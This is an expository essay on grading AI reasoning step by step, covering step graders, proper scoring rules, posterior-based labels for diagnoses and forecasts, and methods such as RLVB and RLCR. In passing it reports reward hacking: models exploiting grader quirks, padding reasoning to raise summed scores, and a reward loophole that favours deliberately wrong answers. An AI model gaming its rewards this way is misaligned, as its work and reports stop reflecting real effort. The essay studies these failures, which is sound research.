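# Step-level feedback for uncertain judgments

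## Step-level feedback, and why it fits deductions better than judgments

Process supervision trains an AI system by grading each step of its reasoning. Developers use it mostly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which write out their reasoning on hard questions before giving a result. Outcome supervision, which is simpler, grades only the result. A teacher marking an algebra exam has a similar choice between checking only the final answer and reading the working to circle the line where a minus sign went missing.

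Researchers developed step-level feedback on mathematics, where a line of working either follows from the lines above it or does not. Much of the reasoning people want from AI depends on judgment instead. A doctor who thinks a patient probably has pneumonia is making a judgment step, and so is an analyst who expects a new tax to change behaviour only slightly. Each asserts how likely or how important something is, though the available evidence does not settle the matter. Such a claim can be reasonable and still turn out wrong, or careless and turn out right, so it is hard to grade.

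### How a step grader works

Nobody can read every line a model writes during training, so developers train another model to grade each step. This second model is called a process reward model (PRM) in the literature, or more plainly a step grader. It learns from worked solutions in which each step is labeled, usually as "correct" or "incorrect". Given the problem and the solution so far, the grader estimates the probability that the latest step is correct, as a number between 0 and 1, and training pushes that number toward the label. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives two standard penalties for the grader's errors. If r is the grader's number and y is the label (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect), one penalty is the squared difference, (r − y)². The other is the logarithmic loss, which is −log r when the step is correct and −log(1 − r) when it is incorrect.

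People can label the steps, but they are slow and expensive. In formal mathematics, labels can come from a proof checker, a program that verifies each line, as in *LeanPRM* (2026). A cheaper method uses rollouts, in which a model finishes the solution many times from a given step. The step's label is the share of attempts that reach the known right answer. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* that a rollout label measures what tends to happen after a step, not whether the step itself was correct.

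Developers can use a trained grader to choose among answers. The model writes, say, a hundred solutions to one problem, and the grader picks the best. In a variant called beam search, the grader discards weak solutions while the model is still writing them. A riskier use is to turn the scores into rewards during training, so that the model produces more of whatever the grader scores highly. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, found that training against a grader built on ground-truth labels quickly led to reward hacking, in which the model exploits quirks of the grader instead of reasoning better.

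### An argument about forecasts, tested on arithmetic

In April 2022, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun published *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes*, an influential early case for grading steps that had little to do with mathematics. They wrote it for Ought, the organisation that was building the research assistant Elicit. Their argument started from a shortage of data, since gathering outcomes for multi-decade forecasts or government policy is "somewhere between expensive and impossible". For example, a developer who wants a model to predict a vaccine's thirty-year effects cannot wait thirty years to grade each prediction.

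People do trust some results they have never seen tested. Astronomers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, even though they hadn't watched a series of similar telescopes succeed. Ought proposed handling long-range questions in a similar way, by breaking the task into short pieces that make sense on their own and having people demonstrate or grade each piece. If someone asks whether iron supplements would help them, one piece is finding the relevant studies, and another is asking whether the people in each study resemble that person.

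There was also a safety argument. A system rewarded for measured outcomes has an incentive to corrupt the measurement, and a more capable system will be better at doing so. Grading actions by how good they look in advance weakens that incentive. A reader of Ought's post objected that whoever runs such a system will face strong pressure to tune it for the final metric anyway. That seems right for a product with daily sales figures. The objection is much weaker for a thirty-year forecast, which has no final metric to tune for, and Ought most wanted the method for tasks of that kind.

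The experiments that followed were on mathematics. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) broadly shared Ought's view that step feedback suits tasks that lack a reliable and complete measure of success. But they ran their experiments on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers, because it allowed a clean comparison. A model that learned only from final answers got 23.5% of the problems wrong, nearly the same as the 22.3% for a model that learned to imitate full human solutions.

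The two models differed more in their reasoning than in their results. Among solutions with the right answer, human raters found a faulty step in 19.8% of those from the answer-trained model and 11.4% of those from the imitator. In one problem, someone goes out three times a day, changes face masks twice each time, and needs enough masks for two days. The model calculated six masks a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", then doubled the six to get the correct answer, 12. The step labels were unreliable even for problems this simple. The 19.8% figure is an average over raters. It falls to 7.9% if both raters must agree that a solution contains an error, and rises to 31.7% if one rater is enough.

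In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI scaled the idea up. They collected about 800,000 human step labels on 75,000 solutions to problems from MATH, a much harder collection. Their step grader chose among 1,860 attempts at each of 500 test problems and picked a correct answer 78.2% of the time, more often than either an outcome grader or a majority vote. The two graders had been trained on different data, so the team also ran a smaller experiment that varied only the type of supervision, with the large step grader supplying the labels instead of humans. Step-level supervision did better at every quantity of data. OpenAI wrote in its announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), that it was unknown how broadly the results would hold beyond mathematics.

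These experiments relied on the answer key more than the name "process supervision" suggests. Uesato and colleagues gave their annotators a reference solution. Lightman and colleagues gave theirs the correct final answer, and mostly chose to show them solutions that the current grader rated highly but that were wrong according to the key. Anyone grading the steps of a forecast for 2050 would have neither a reference solution nor a known answer.

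The method has since spread to web navigation, translation, medicine and other fields, although Zheng and colleagues judge that step graders carry over to new fields less well than outcome graders do. But *PRO-Step* (2026) describes research on step graders as still concentrated on formal reasoning, where logic can verify a step. For AI agents, which take actions as well as write, *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the correctness of a single action is not clear-cut and that developers have to estimate it from eventual outcomes. Ought expected data on those outcomes to be missing.

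### Rules that only a deduction can bear

Mathematics also shaped how researchers label steps and combine the labels. They usually mark each step right or wrong, stop at the first wrong step, and count everything after it as wrong. The whole solution then gets the rating of its worst step.

*Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) notes that earlier work had never formally defined a correct step, and offers a definition that ties these rules together: the answer is correct if and only if every step is correct. The face-mask solution violates this definition because it has an incorrect step but a correct answer. Still, Uesato and colleagues argue that faulty steps in mathematics usually lead to wrong answers, so the definition is a tolerable idealisation there, whereas judgments routinely violate it.

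Suppose a model gives a patient with sudden breathlessness a 20% chance of having a blood clot in the lung, and a scan then finds one. If one in five such patients has a clot, 20% was the right estimate, and labeling it "incorrect" would train the model to give a worse one next time. A yes/no label also can't show that 25% would have been nearly as good and 90% terrible. Lightman and colleagues allowed a third label, "neutral", but it covered steps that were technically valid yet unhelpful or subtly misleading, and they counted it as "correct" when scoring.

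They stopped labelling at the first error partly to keep costs down and make the comparison with outcome supervision fair. Gadetsky and colleagues add that the meaning of "correct" may become ambiguous once a solution has gone wrong. For a diagnosis, this rule leaves too much ungraded. Suppose reviewers think the opening estimate of 20% was too low because the patient had just had surgery. In its next two steps, the model orders the scan anyway and revises the estimate based on the result. Reviewers would grade neither step, though the choice of scan may have mattered more to the patient than the opening estimate.

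Counting those later steps as wrong would be worse. Jia and colleagues justify the practice by arguing that once part of a solution contains a mistake, every longer version contains it too. That is true of a proof, but an investigation takes in new evidence from outside, which can correct a bad early guess. Under this rule, a model would get no credit for revising its guess. Even for mathematics, Jia and colleagues leave self-correction out of their main analysis and treat it in an appendix.

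The weakest-step rule also fits deductions better than judgments. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the grader's probabilities together to get the chance that every step is correct, and also tried taking the lowest one. The choice barely mattered on MATH, where multiplying scored 78.2% and taking the lowest scored 77.6%, but it can matter a great deal for judgments. Suppose an analyst makes ten independent judgments, each 90% likely to be right. The chance that all ten are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so a grader that multiplies would mark the analysis as probably bad. But suppose the conclusion, perhaps that a policy will do more good than harm, holds as long as at least six of the ten judgments are right. The chance of that is 99.8%. If the conclusion needs at least eight, the chance is 93%.

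Some policy arguments do depend on every step. If all ten conditions must hold, 35% is the right figure and a useful warning. The right way to combine the scores depends on how the steps support the conclusion, which a fixed rule ignores. Taking the lowest score instead of the product removes the penalty for length, but then the least certain claim determines the grade for the whole analysis. If the grader scores claims by how likely they are to be true, a model can raise its grade by leaving out every claim it would honestly describe as "perhaps 55%" likely.

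Dropping the rule also has a drawback. The obvious replacement is to add up the step scores, and *Stop Summation* (2025) documents a training run in which a model scored this way learned to write steps that resembled thinking and never solved the problem. Scoring by the minimum prevents this, because extra steps cannot raise the score. Judgments would, if anything, encourage more padding, since a model can always add another safe remark to an analysis.

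### Right diagnoses after weak first steps

In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) found good results alongside weak intermediate steps. The team, based largely at the hospital system Mass General Brigham, gave 21 language models 29 published cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case unfolded in stages. The model was first asked for a differential diagnosis, the set of conditions that could explain the findings so far, and then answered questions about tests, the final diagnosis and treatment. Every model worked through every case three times, and medical students scored the 16,254 responses against the manual's answer keys.

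Every model named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when it had all the relevant information, according to *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, Mass General Brigham's press release on the study. Failure rates on the differential diagnosis often exceeded 80%.

The 80% figure comes from strict scoring. An answer failed unless it included every correct option and no incorrect one, so a list that missed one condition out of six counted the same as a blank page. This is the weakest-step rule applied to a list. In the study's regression on accuracy, which evidently gives partial credit, the differential questions scored about 21 percentage points below the final-diagnosis questions. That gap is still large, but much smaller than the one between the headline figures. The researchers also left optional reasoning settings off, used models available by the end of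 2025, and did not test any doctors for comparison. All this makes the results poor evidence that AI diagnoses worse than people do.

These cases are better evidence about grading. The researchers gave each model the next batch of findings whether or not it had passed the differential, so a model could reach the correct final diagnosis without any help from its first list. Outcome supervision would then reward the poor list along with everything that followed. Rao and colleagues similarly worry that rewarding only correct final answers will reinforce a habit of settling on one answer too early. Grading up to the first error would have the opposite problem, because one missing condition at the start would fail the whole case, even if the final diagnosis was correct. Neither method would tell the model how good its list was.

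### Grading a probability

Forecasters have better tools for claims that are neither valid nor invalid. The most familiar is calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency with which claims prove true. If a model gives 70% to each of a hundred claims, about seventy should prove true; if only fifty do, the model is overconfident. Calibration is a property of many claims, and it is not enough by itself. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

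The Brier score is calculated separately for each claim. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event occurs and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. For yes/no questions, the score runs from 0 to 1, and lower scores are better. Some studies instead add up the squared differences over all possible answers, which makes the range 0 to 2.

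The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes 70% and reports it has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 100% gives 0.30 and retreating to 50% gives 0.25, which are both worse. Without the squaring, the score would be the plain gap between forecast and result. The honest 70% would then have an expected score of 0.42 and the exaggerated 100% would have 0.30, so the rule would reward exaggeration.

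The squared gap is also one of the two penalties that developers use to train step graders, and the other, the logarithmic loss, is a proper scoring rule too. Training therefore already pushes a step grader toward calibrated probabilities, though imperfectly. Lightman and colleagues noticed that their grader leaned slightly toward calling steps correct, so they treated a step as wrong whenever the grader gave it more than a 20% chance of being wrong. The arithmetic of step grading can thus carry over to judgments almost unchanged. The difficulty is the label, y, which in a proof records whether the step is valid, but for the doctor's 20%, someone first has to decide what it should record.

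## What a label on a judgment should measure

Doctors seldom write their judgments as numbers. A note might read: "Possible clot in the lung given the swollen calf, though pneumonia could explain the breathlessness. Get a heart ultrasound before deciding." A step grader can do little with "possible", but the note implies four checkable judgments: how likely a clot seemed at first, how much weight to give each finding, how likely a clot is now, and whether to gather more evidence or conclude.

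Suppose the patient is a 58-year-old woman who arrives at an emergency department suddenly short of breath, and that 15% of patients like her have a clot in the lung. The doctor finds that her left calf is swollen and tender, which makes a clot more likely because many lung clots start in the leg. A chest X-ray then shows a hazy patch that could be pneumonia, which would offer another explanation for her symptoms. An ultrasound then shows that the right side of her heart is enlarged, which can happen when a clot blocks the arteries to the lungs. With the illustrative numbers below, the probability of a clot rises from 15% to 40%, falls to 30%, and then rises to 75%.

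### Turning the note into numbers

The weight of a finding is its likelihood ratio, which is how often the finding appears in people who have the condition divided by how often it appears in people who do not. Jaeschke, Guyatt and Sackett, in *Users' Guides to the Medical Literature*, illustrate this with data on an older kind of lung scan. Among 251 patients with a clot, 102 (40.6%) had the most suspicious result. Among 630 patients without one, 14 (2.2%) did. The ratio is about 18, so that result is strong evidence of a clot. A ratio of 1 leaves the probability unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers it.

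To apply a ratio, the doctor converts the probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the odds by the ratio, and converts back with odds/(1 + odds).

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds of a clot | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the findings | | 0.15/0.85 = 0.176 | 15% |
| Swollen calf | 3.8 | 0.176 × 3.8 = 0.67 | 40% |
| Hazy patch on X-ray | 0.64 | 0.67 × 0.64 = 0.43 | 30% |
| Enlarged right heart | 7 | 0.43 × 7 = 3.0 | 75% |

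These ratios are realistic, though the last is on the high side. In the pooled studies in *Clinical Method Applied to Focused Ultrasound*, about 54% of patients with a clot and 12% of those without had an enlarged right heart chamber, a ratio of about 4.6.

The starting probability and the weight need separate labels because errors in them can cancel. A model that starts at 30% and gives the calf a ratio of only 1.6 also ends up near 40%. A grader that saw only the 40% would miss both mistakes.

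Whether to conclude depends on how harmful a mistake would be as well as on the probability. For a lung clot, Jaeschke and colleagues suggest treating at 80% or above, dropping the diagnosis at 10% or below, and testing further in between, though they leave doctors free to choose other thresholds. By those thresholds, the woman needs more tests at every stage, even at 75%, where the next test would be a definitive scan.

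Developers can ask a model to write these numbers down, or have a second model extract them from the first model's ordinary prose. *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the second method with models that were choosing chemistry experiments. The second model read 13,484 pieces of reasoning and estimated how likely the first model thought each option was to belong to the best candidate. Its estimates correlated at 0.76 with beliefs that the team inferred from the experiments the models chose. This is decent evidence that the extracted numbers reflect the beliefs a model acts on, though it doesn't show that the numbers are right.

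### Truth, evidence or expert opinion

At the second stage, after the X-ray, the model estimates the probability of a clot, and we compare that estimate with the label y. The label could be the truth, which is 1 if a later scan finds a clot and 0 if it doesn't. It could be the posterior probability, here 0.30, which is the probability supported by the evidence available at that step, whether or not a clot is found later. Or it could be the probability competent judges would give after reading the same file, perhaps an average of 35% from a panel of chest physicians.

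Suppose one model gives a 30% probability of a clot and recommends the ultrasound, while another gives 95%, and the woman turns out to have a clot. With the truth as the label, the first model gets a Brier score of (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 and the second gets (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025, which is nearly perfect even though the evidence didn't justify its confidence. With the 30% posterior as the label, the first model scores 0 and the second scores (0.95 − 0.3)² = 0.42, and neither score would change if the scan had found nothing.

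Truth labels do better over many patients. If 30% of the patients with this evidence have a clot, the cautious model averages 0.21 and the overconfident one 0.63, so the ranking comes out right. More generally, when the posterior is q and a model states p, its average score against the truth is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is the model's score against the posterior. The second is luck, which the model can't affect. Truth labels are therefore noisy but unbiased, provided the developer uses a proper scoring rule. The noise is considerable, though. To distinguish a model that assigns 30% from one that assigns 40%, a developer would need outcomes for roughly 340 patients with this same evidence before the average difference reached twice its standard error.

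Plain outcome supervision has a worse problem, because it usually gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. A model that stops at a 30% probability of a clot and writes "no clot" would be right for seven patients in ten. For each of them, it would get the same reward as a model that ordered the scan and read it correctly. For each of the three patients it sends home with a clot, it would get 0 and no further penalty.

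Using the posterior as the label also separates two kinds of error. A stated probability can miss the truth because the model lacked information or because it misreported the information it had, and this label penalizes only misreporting. Failing to look for available information is also a mistake, but the label on the choice to continue or conclude covers it.

### Graders who know how it turned out

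People who try to grade reasoning tend to let the result affect their grade once they know it. Psychologists call this outcome bias. Baron and Hershey demonstrated it in a 1988 experiment with 20 participants, and Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, ran a version with 692. Participants read about a 55-year-old man whose heart condition had forced him to stop working. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. He, or in some versions his physician, decides to go ahead. About half the participants then read that the operation succeeded and the rest that it failed. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), they rated the decision 1.78 on average after a success and 0.68 after a failure.

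An outcome can be fair evidence about a decision when the grader doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. A patient's death might suggest that the surgeon overlooked something. That reasoning is weak here because everyone read the same facts, including the 8%. But most participants didn't think they were making a mistake. When the researchers asked whether the outcome should count, participants leaned strongly toward yes. Only 44 people said it should not, and even they rated the decision 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure.

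The study used a single scenario and a small group of 44, but the precaution it suggests is easy to take. The annotators in the mathematics experiments could see the answer, which helped them find errors. Annotators of a diagnosis or a forecast should work without knowing the outcome, or their labels will partly reflect luck.

### When a program can compute the posterior

In some artificial tasks a program can calculate exactly what the evidence supports, so researchers can compare evidence and truth as training targets. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) had language models recommend flights to a simulated customer over five rounds. In each round the model picked one of three flights and then learned which one the customer preferred. It had to work out from the customer's choices how much the customer cared about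 price, duration, stops and departure time.

There were only 624 possible customers, so a program could keep an exact probability for each and recommend a flight on that basis. The team trained one copy of each of three models on the customers' true choices and another on the program's recommendations, which were often wrong in the early rounds. After five rounds, the copies trained on the recommendations were right 76%, 75% and 68% of the time, compared with 61%, 62% and 53% for the copies trained on the true choices.

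Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, examined one pair of these models more closely. The model that had learned from the guesses agreed with the program's choice 84% of the time, against 69% for the other. Its uncertainty also tracked the program's more closely, with a correlation of 0.61 against 0.30. The labels in these experiments were choices based on the posterior, and the models never saw the probabilities. Still, when Qiu and colleagues asked the models to rate a customer's preferences from 1 to 5, those that had learned from the guesses gave more accurate ratings.

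### Rewarding each step against the posterior

Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Beliefs (RLVB) uses the posterior to reward every step an AI agent takes. Sin, Feng and colleagues introduced it in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (November 2026) because agents often answer before they have enough evidence.

In their cups task, a red cylinder is under one of four cups. The agent lifts cups one at a time and answers when it is ready. Before each action, it writes a line listing the cups it still considers possible. Suppose it has lifted cup 1, which hid a green cylinder, and cup 3, which hid nothing. The red cylinder must be under cup 2 or cup 4, with a probability of one half each.

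The simulator that runs the game can compute this exactly, because it knows the starting probabilities and what each lift would reveal wherever the cylinder was. It uses Bayes' rule, which is also the rule behind the odds arithmetic for the lung clot:

b(θ) ∝ p₀(θ) × p(o₁ | θ) × p(o₂ | θ) × …

Here θ is a possible hiding place and p₀(θ) is its starting probability. Each p(o | θ) is the probability of what the agent saw, given the actions it took, if the cylinder were in that place. In these games every such probability is 0 or 1. The calculation therefore removes the places the evidence has excluded and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.

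A second program, the teacher, uses the posterior b to decide what to do next. It weighs the chance of being right if it answers now against what another lift would probably reveal, and gives each possible action a probability. The full reward for a turn is

R = log π\*(u | b) + S_dec + η(S + W).

The first term is the log probability that the teacher would take the agent's action, u. The other terms score the line the agent wrote. S_dec measures whether acting on that line would be a good decision, S measures how well the line matches the posterior, and W penalises listing answers that the evidence has excluded. The weight η is small. The main version of RLVB drops these other terms, so its reward scores only the action, not the written belief.

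Sin and colleagues compare four possible turns after the two lifts:

| Cups listed as possible | Action | RLVB's action score | Score from a judge that sees the cylinder | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | Lift cup 2 | 0.00 | 1/2 | Comes later |
| All | Lift cup 2 | 0.00 | 1/4 | Comes later |
| 2 and 4 | Answer cup 4 | −7.42 | 1/2 | 1 or 0 |
| Only 4 | Answer cup 4 | −7.42 | 1 or 0 | 1 or 0 |

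Under RLVB, answering "cup 4" scores −7.42 whether or not the cylinder is there. That score means the teacher would almost never guess at this point (e^−7.42 is about 0.0006). The judge that sees the cylinder gives only half marks to the correct belief, "2 and 4", but full marks to "only 4" when that guess is lucky. The outcome reward also gives credit for a lucky guess.

The team trained three small models that take images and text as input, using a collection of games called HiddenGames. They tested the models on new versions of those games and on two benchmarks not used in training: Pro-Worlds, in which the agent explores a picture through a small window, and RoboQuest, a set of search tasks in simulated kitchens. RLVB raised accuracy for every model on every benchmark, by 17.1 percentage points on average. Two common methods that rewarded only the outcome lowered average accuracy by 1.0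 and 5.1 points. Combining outcome rewards with a judge that had access to the hidden answer and graded the agent's stated beliefs raised it by 7.9 points.

RLVB's advantage came from waiting for sufficient evidence before answering. The researchers counted the evidence as sufficient once the posterior of the leading answer reached 95%. RoboQuest has no exact posterior, so there the agent had to meet every evidence requirement of the task. RLVB agents reached that standard before answering in 51% of episodes on HiddenGames, 12% on Pro-Worlds and 74% on RoboQuest, compared with 8%, 0.4% and 36% for the untrained models, and 20%, 3% and 57% for those trained with the judge.

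The methods in these comparisons differed in more than the label. RLVB compared several possible turns from the same point in a game, while the outcome-based methods learned from whole episodes. The judge graded only beliefs, and the outcome reward covered the decision to answer. Some of RLVB's lead may therefore come from more precise feedback on each decision, but the experiment can't show how much.

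The agents also didn't become consistently better at stating what the evidence showed. On HiddenGames, the share of lines that listed exactly the right possibilities rose from 48% to 60% for one model, mainly because it wrote fewer unreadable lines, and fell for the other two. On Pro-Worlds, it fell for all three. At points in a game that both trained and untrained agents reached, the trained agents did somewhat better and were slower to settle on a single answer. But with the same amount of evidence, their final answers were no more accurate than before.

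The agents did become more likely to act on their own lines. On turns where the evidence was insufficient and the line still named several possibilities, untrained models answered anyway between 3% and 68% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark. After RLVB, the range was 0.1% to 2.2%. Adding the belief terms to reward the line directly didn't raise accuracy, and one model trained on those terms alone scored 24.6% on HiddenGames, compared with 24.5% without any training.

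For the woman with the suspected clot, RLVB would address the error of writing "30%" and then sending her home. That error is worth fixing, and step labels on the choice to continue or conclude look like the best-supported use of a posterior so far. Much less evidence supports labels on the probability itself. An RLVB line can only list possibilities, so it can't distinguish 30% from 40%.

### Patients and policies have no simulator

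RLVB needs a task with known rules, as Sin and colleagues acknowledge. For the woman's diagnosis, that would mean knowing the 15%, all three likelihood ratios, and that multiplying them is legitimate. Doctors rarely know all of this. According to Jaeschke and colleagues, researchers have not measured the ratios for most items in a patient's history and physical examination, so doctors often rely on experience, and their starting estimates vary widely.

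They recommend trying the highest and lowest plausible starting points to see whether the decision changes. If reasonable doctors would start the woman between 10% and 20%, the same three findings give a probability between 65% and 81%, and the top of that range crosses the threshold for treatment. Keeping the 15% but replacing the illustrative ratio of 7 with the published 4.6 gives about 66%. A grader that treated 75% as the exact posterior would mark models against a number that is uncertain by about ten points.

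Likelihood ratios also shift between groups of patients. Jaeschke and colleagues cite a quick urine test for infection. A negative result has a ratio of about 0.2 in patients with clear symptoms, but over 0.5 in patients who seemed unlikely to have an infection, so it does little to rule out infection in the second group. Ratios also can't simply be multiplied when findings are related. If a second sign of strain on the right heart also had a ratio of 7 but appeared in exactly the same patients as the first, multiplying by 7 again would take the woman from 75% to 95% without any new information.

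Policy analysts usually have less data to work with than hospitals, which see thousands of breathless patients, because nobody can observe thousands of similar countries introducing the same tax. To compute a posterior, an analyst would have to list the ways the tax might play out, give each a starting probability, and say how likely the results of a pilot scheme would be under each one. Exact calculation can be impractical even for much simpler problems. Qiu and colleagues could enumerate their flight customers, but they found it difficult to build a similar program for people shopping for real products. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026), which trains language models to write down a Bayesian program's beliefs before acting, computes those beliefs exactly for logic-circuit puzzles but has to approximate them for people's taste in films. Akke and colleagues also compared their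 models with a Bayesian program, which they describe as a diagnostic tool rather than a standard of optimal reasoning.

Developers who want step labels for diagnosis, forecasting or policy therefore have to use substitutes for the posterior. An outcome is a single noisy draw from the posterior, and a panel of experts can estimate it. Written standards test whether the reasoning followed practices that tend to produce a sound estimate. Coherence checks test only whether the stated probabilities could all be correct together.

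## Scoring stated probabilities against what happened

Outcomes are the easiest substitute for the posterior to use because nobody has to judge the reasoning. The developer only has to wait to see whether the event occurs, then apply a proper scoring rule to the stated probability. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a rule strictly proper if reporting the true probability is the only way to get the best expected score. The Brier score and the logarithmic loss are both strictly proper, and the proofs take a few lines.

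If the evidence supports a probability q and the model states p, the expected Brier score works out to the sum of error and luck given earlier:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the error, (p − q)², depends on p, and it is smallest when p = q.

The expected logarithmic loss is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p). Its slope, as p changes, is

(p − q) / (p(1 − p)).

The slope is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it, so the loss is lowest when p equals q.

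Lower is better for both penalties, so developers flip the sign to turn them into rewards. Statisticians use both lower-is-better and higher-is-better scores, though *Proper scoring rules for estimation*, a 2025 overview, notes that most recent work treats lower as better.

### One outcome and thousands of outcomes

In the lung-clot example, one outcome favoured the overconfident model, but the average over many patients ranked the two models correctly. This averaging also works when the questions differ. Each outcome pushes the model a little toward whatever happened, and under a proper scoring rule the average push is toward the posterior. Over thousands of different questions, the luck largely cancels out, leaving the patterns the questions share, such as announced deals often missing their deadlines.

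Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, demonstrated this with invented data. They generated 10,000 yes/no questions in 20 categories, gave each category a hidden rate of "yes" answers, and drew one answer per question. Under three of the four training methods, a simple model learned probabilities that differed from the observed frequencies by 0.005 or less on average. The fourth method failed because of how it rescaled the rewards, a problem that also affects forecasts of real events.

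Sometimes a developer learns even less than the outcome. A hospital that sends a patient to the heart clinic may find out that this was the wrong clinic without finding out which one was right. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a reward for such cases. The model picks an option a at random, using its own probabilities p_a, and receives c_a − p_a, where c_a is 1 if the option was right and 0 if it was wrong. The average push on the model is then

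Σ p_a(c_a − p_a)∇log p_a = −½ ∇Σ(p_a − c_a)²,

where ∇ stands for the direction in which a quantity rises fastest as the model's internal settings change. The right-hand side is half the push that the Brier score would give if the developer knew the correct option. Subtracting p_a is essential. If the reward were c_a alone, the model would do best by putting all its probability on the likeliest option, which would make it overconfident.

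### Why a calibrated forecast can be useless

In 1973 Allan Murphy published a way to split the Brier score into three parts. Sort N forecasts into groups that share a stated probability. Group k contains n_k forecasts, its stated probability is p_k, and the event occurs in a fraction o_k of its cases. If the event occurs in a fraction o of all cases, then

Brier score = (1/N)Σn_k(p_k − o_k)² − (1/N)Σn_k(o_k − o)² + o(1 − o).

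The first part, reliability, measures miscalibration, so lower is better despite the name. The second, resolution, measures how well the forecaster separates likely cases from unlikely ones. The third, uncertainty, depends only on the events.

Suppose that in the city where it rains on 30% of days, someone who studies the morning sky carefully can divide the days into two halves, one with rain on 10% of days and the other with rain on 50%. Three forecasters would score as follows.

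| Forecast | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% every day | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 10% or 50%, according to the sky | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| 0% or 60%, according to the sky | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.18 |

The constant forecast fails on resolution, and the overconfident forecaster in the last row is more useful despite being miscalibrated. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the goal as forecasts that are as sharp as possible while remaining calibrated. A sharp forecast gives a probability far from the average, such as 5% or 90%.

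Researchers often report calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, usually computed after sorting forecasts into ten bins. A forecaster who always gave the event's overall frequency as the probability would score a perfect 0.

### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

Many tasks call for an answer as well as a probability. A doctor names a diagnosis and says how sure she is. Plain outcome supervision grades only the answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed grading both, in a method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model writes out its reasoning, gives an answer, discusses what might be wrong with it, and states a confidence q. Its reward is

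R = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one earns −0.81. A wrong answer at 10% confidence earns −0.01.

With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. The correctness reward removes this loophole. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states p as its confidence, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². That rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

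Replacing the Brier penalty with the logarithmic loss would bring the loophole back. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would still earn zero, but an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right would have an expected reward of 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07. The model would earn more by giving a deliberately wrong answer whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. Making the correctness reward five times as large would lower that threshold to about 2%, but no finite reward would lower it to zero.

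At a stated confidence q, the Brier penalty for a right answer exceeds the penalty for a wrong one by (1 − q)² − q² = 1 − 2q. This difference is never more than 1, so a correctness reward of 1 always offsets it. Under the logarithmic loss, the difference is log((1 − q)/q), which grows without limit as q approaches zero, so no fixed correctness reward can always offset it.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed at least one necessary paragraph from two-thirds of the training questions so that the answers would often be uncertain. On test questions with all the necessary paragraphs, a version trained only on correctness got 63.0% right and had a calibration error of 0.37. That error matches the 37% of questions it got wrong, so its stated confidence must have been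 near 100% almost every time. RLCR got 62.1% right with a calibration error of 0.03.

However, much of that improvement could come from learning the model's average accuracy. A model that was right 62.1% of the time and always said "62%" would have almost no calibration error and a Brier score of about 0.235. RLCR scored 0.21, so it had learned to distinguish its better answers from its worse ones, but only slightly.

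On six other sets of questions, including trivia, mathematics and graduate-level science, RLCR's calibration error was 0.21, compared with 0.40 for the untrained model and 0.46 for the correctness-only model. RLCR helped considerably outside its training field, but an average gap of 21 percentage points between confidence and accuracy is still large. The RLCR model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

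The reward improved calibration more than the discussion of doubts did. Asking the correctness-only model to discuss its doubts lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model still had an error of 0.09 when the researchers told it to skip the discussion.

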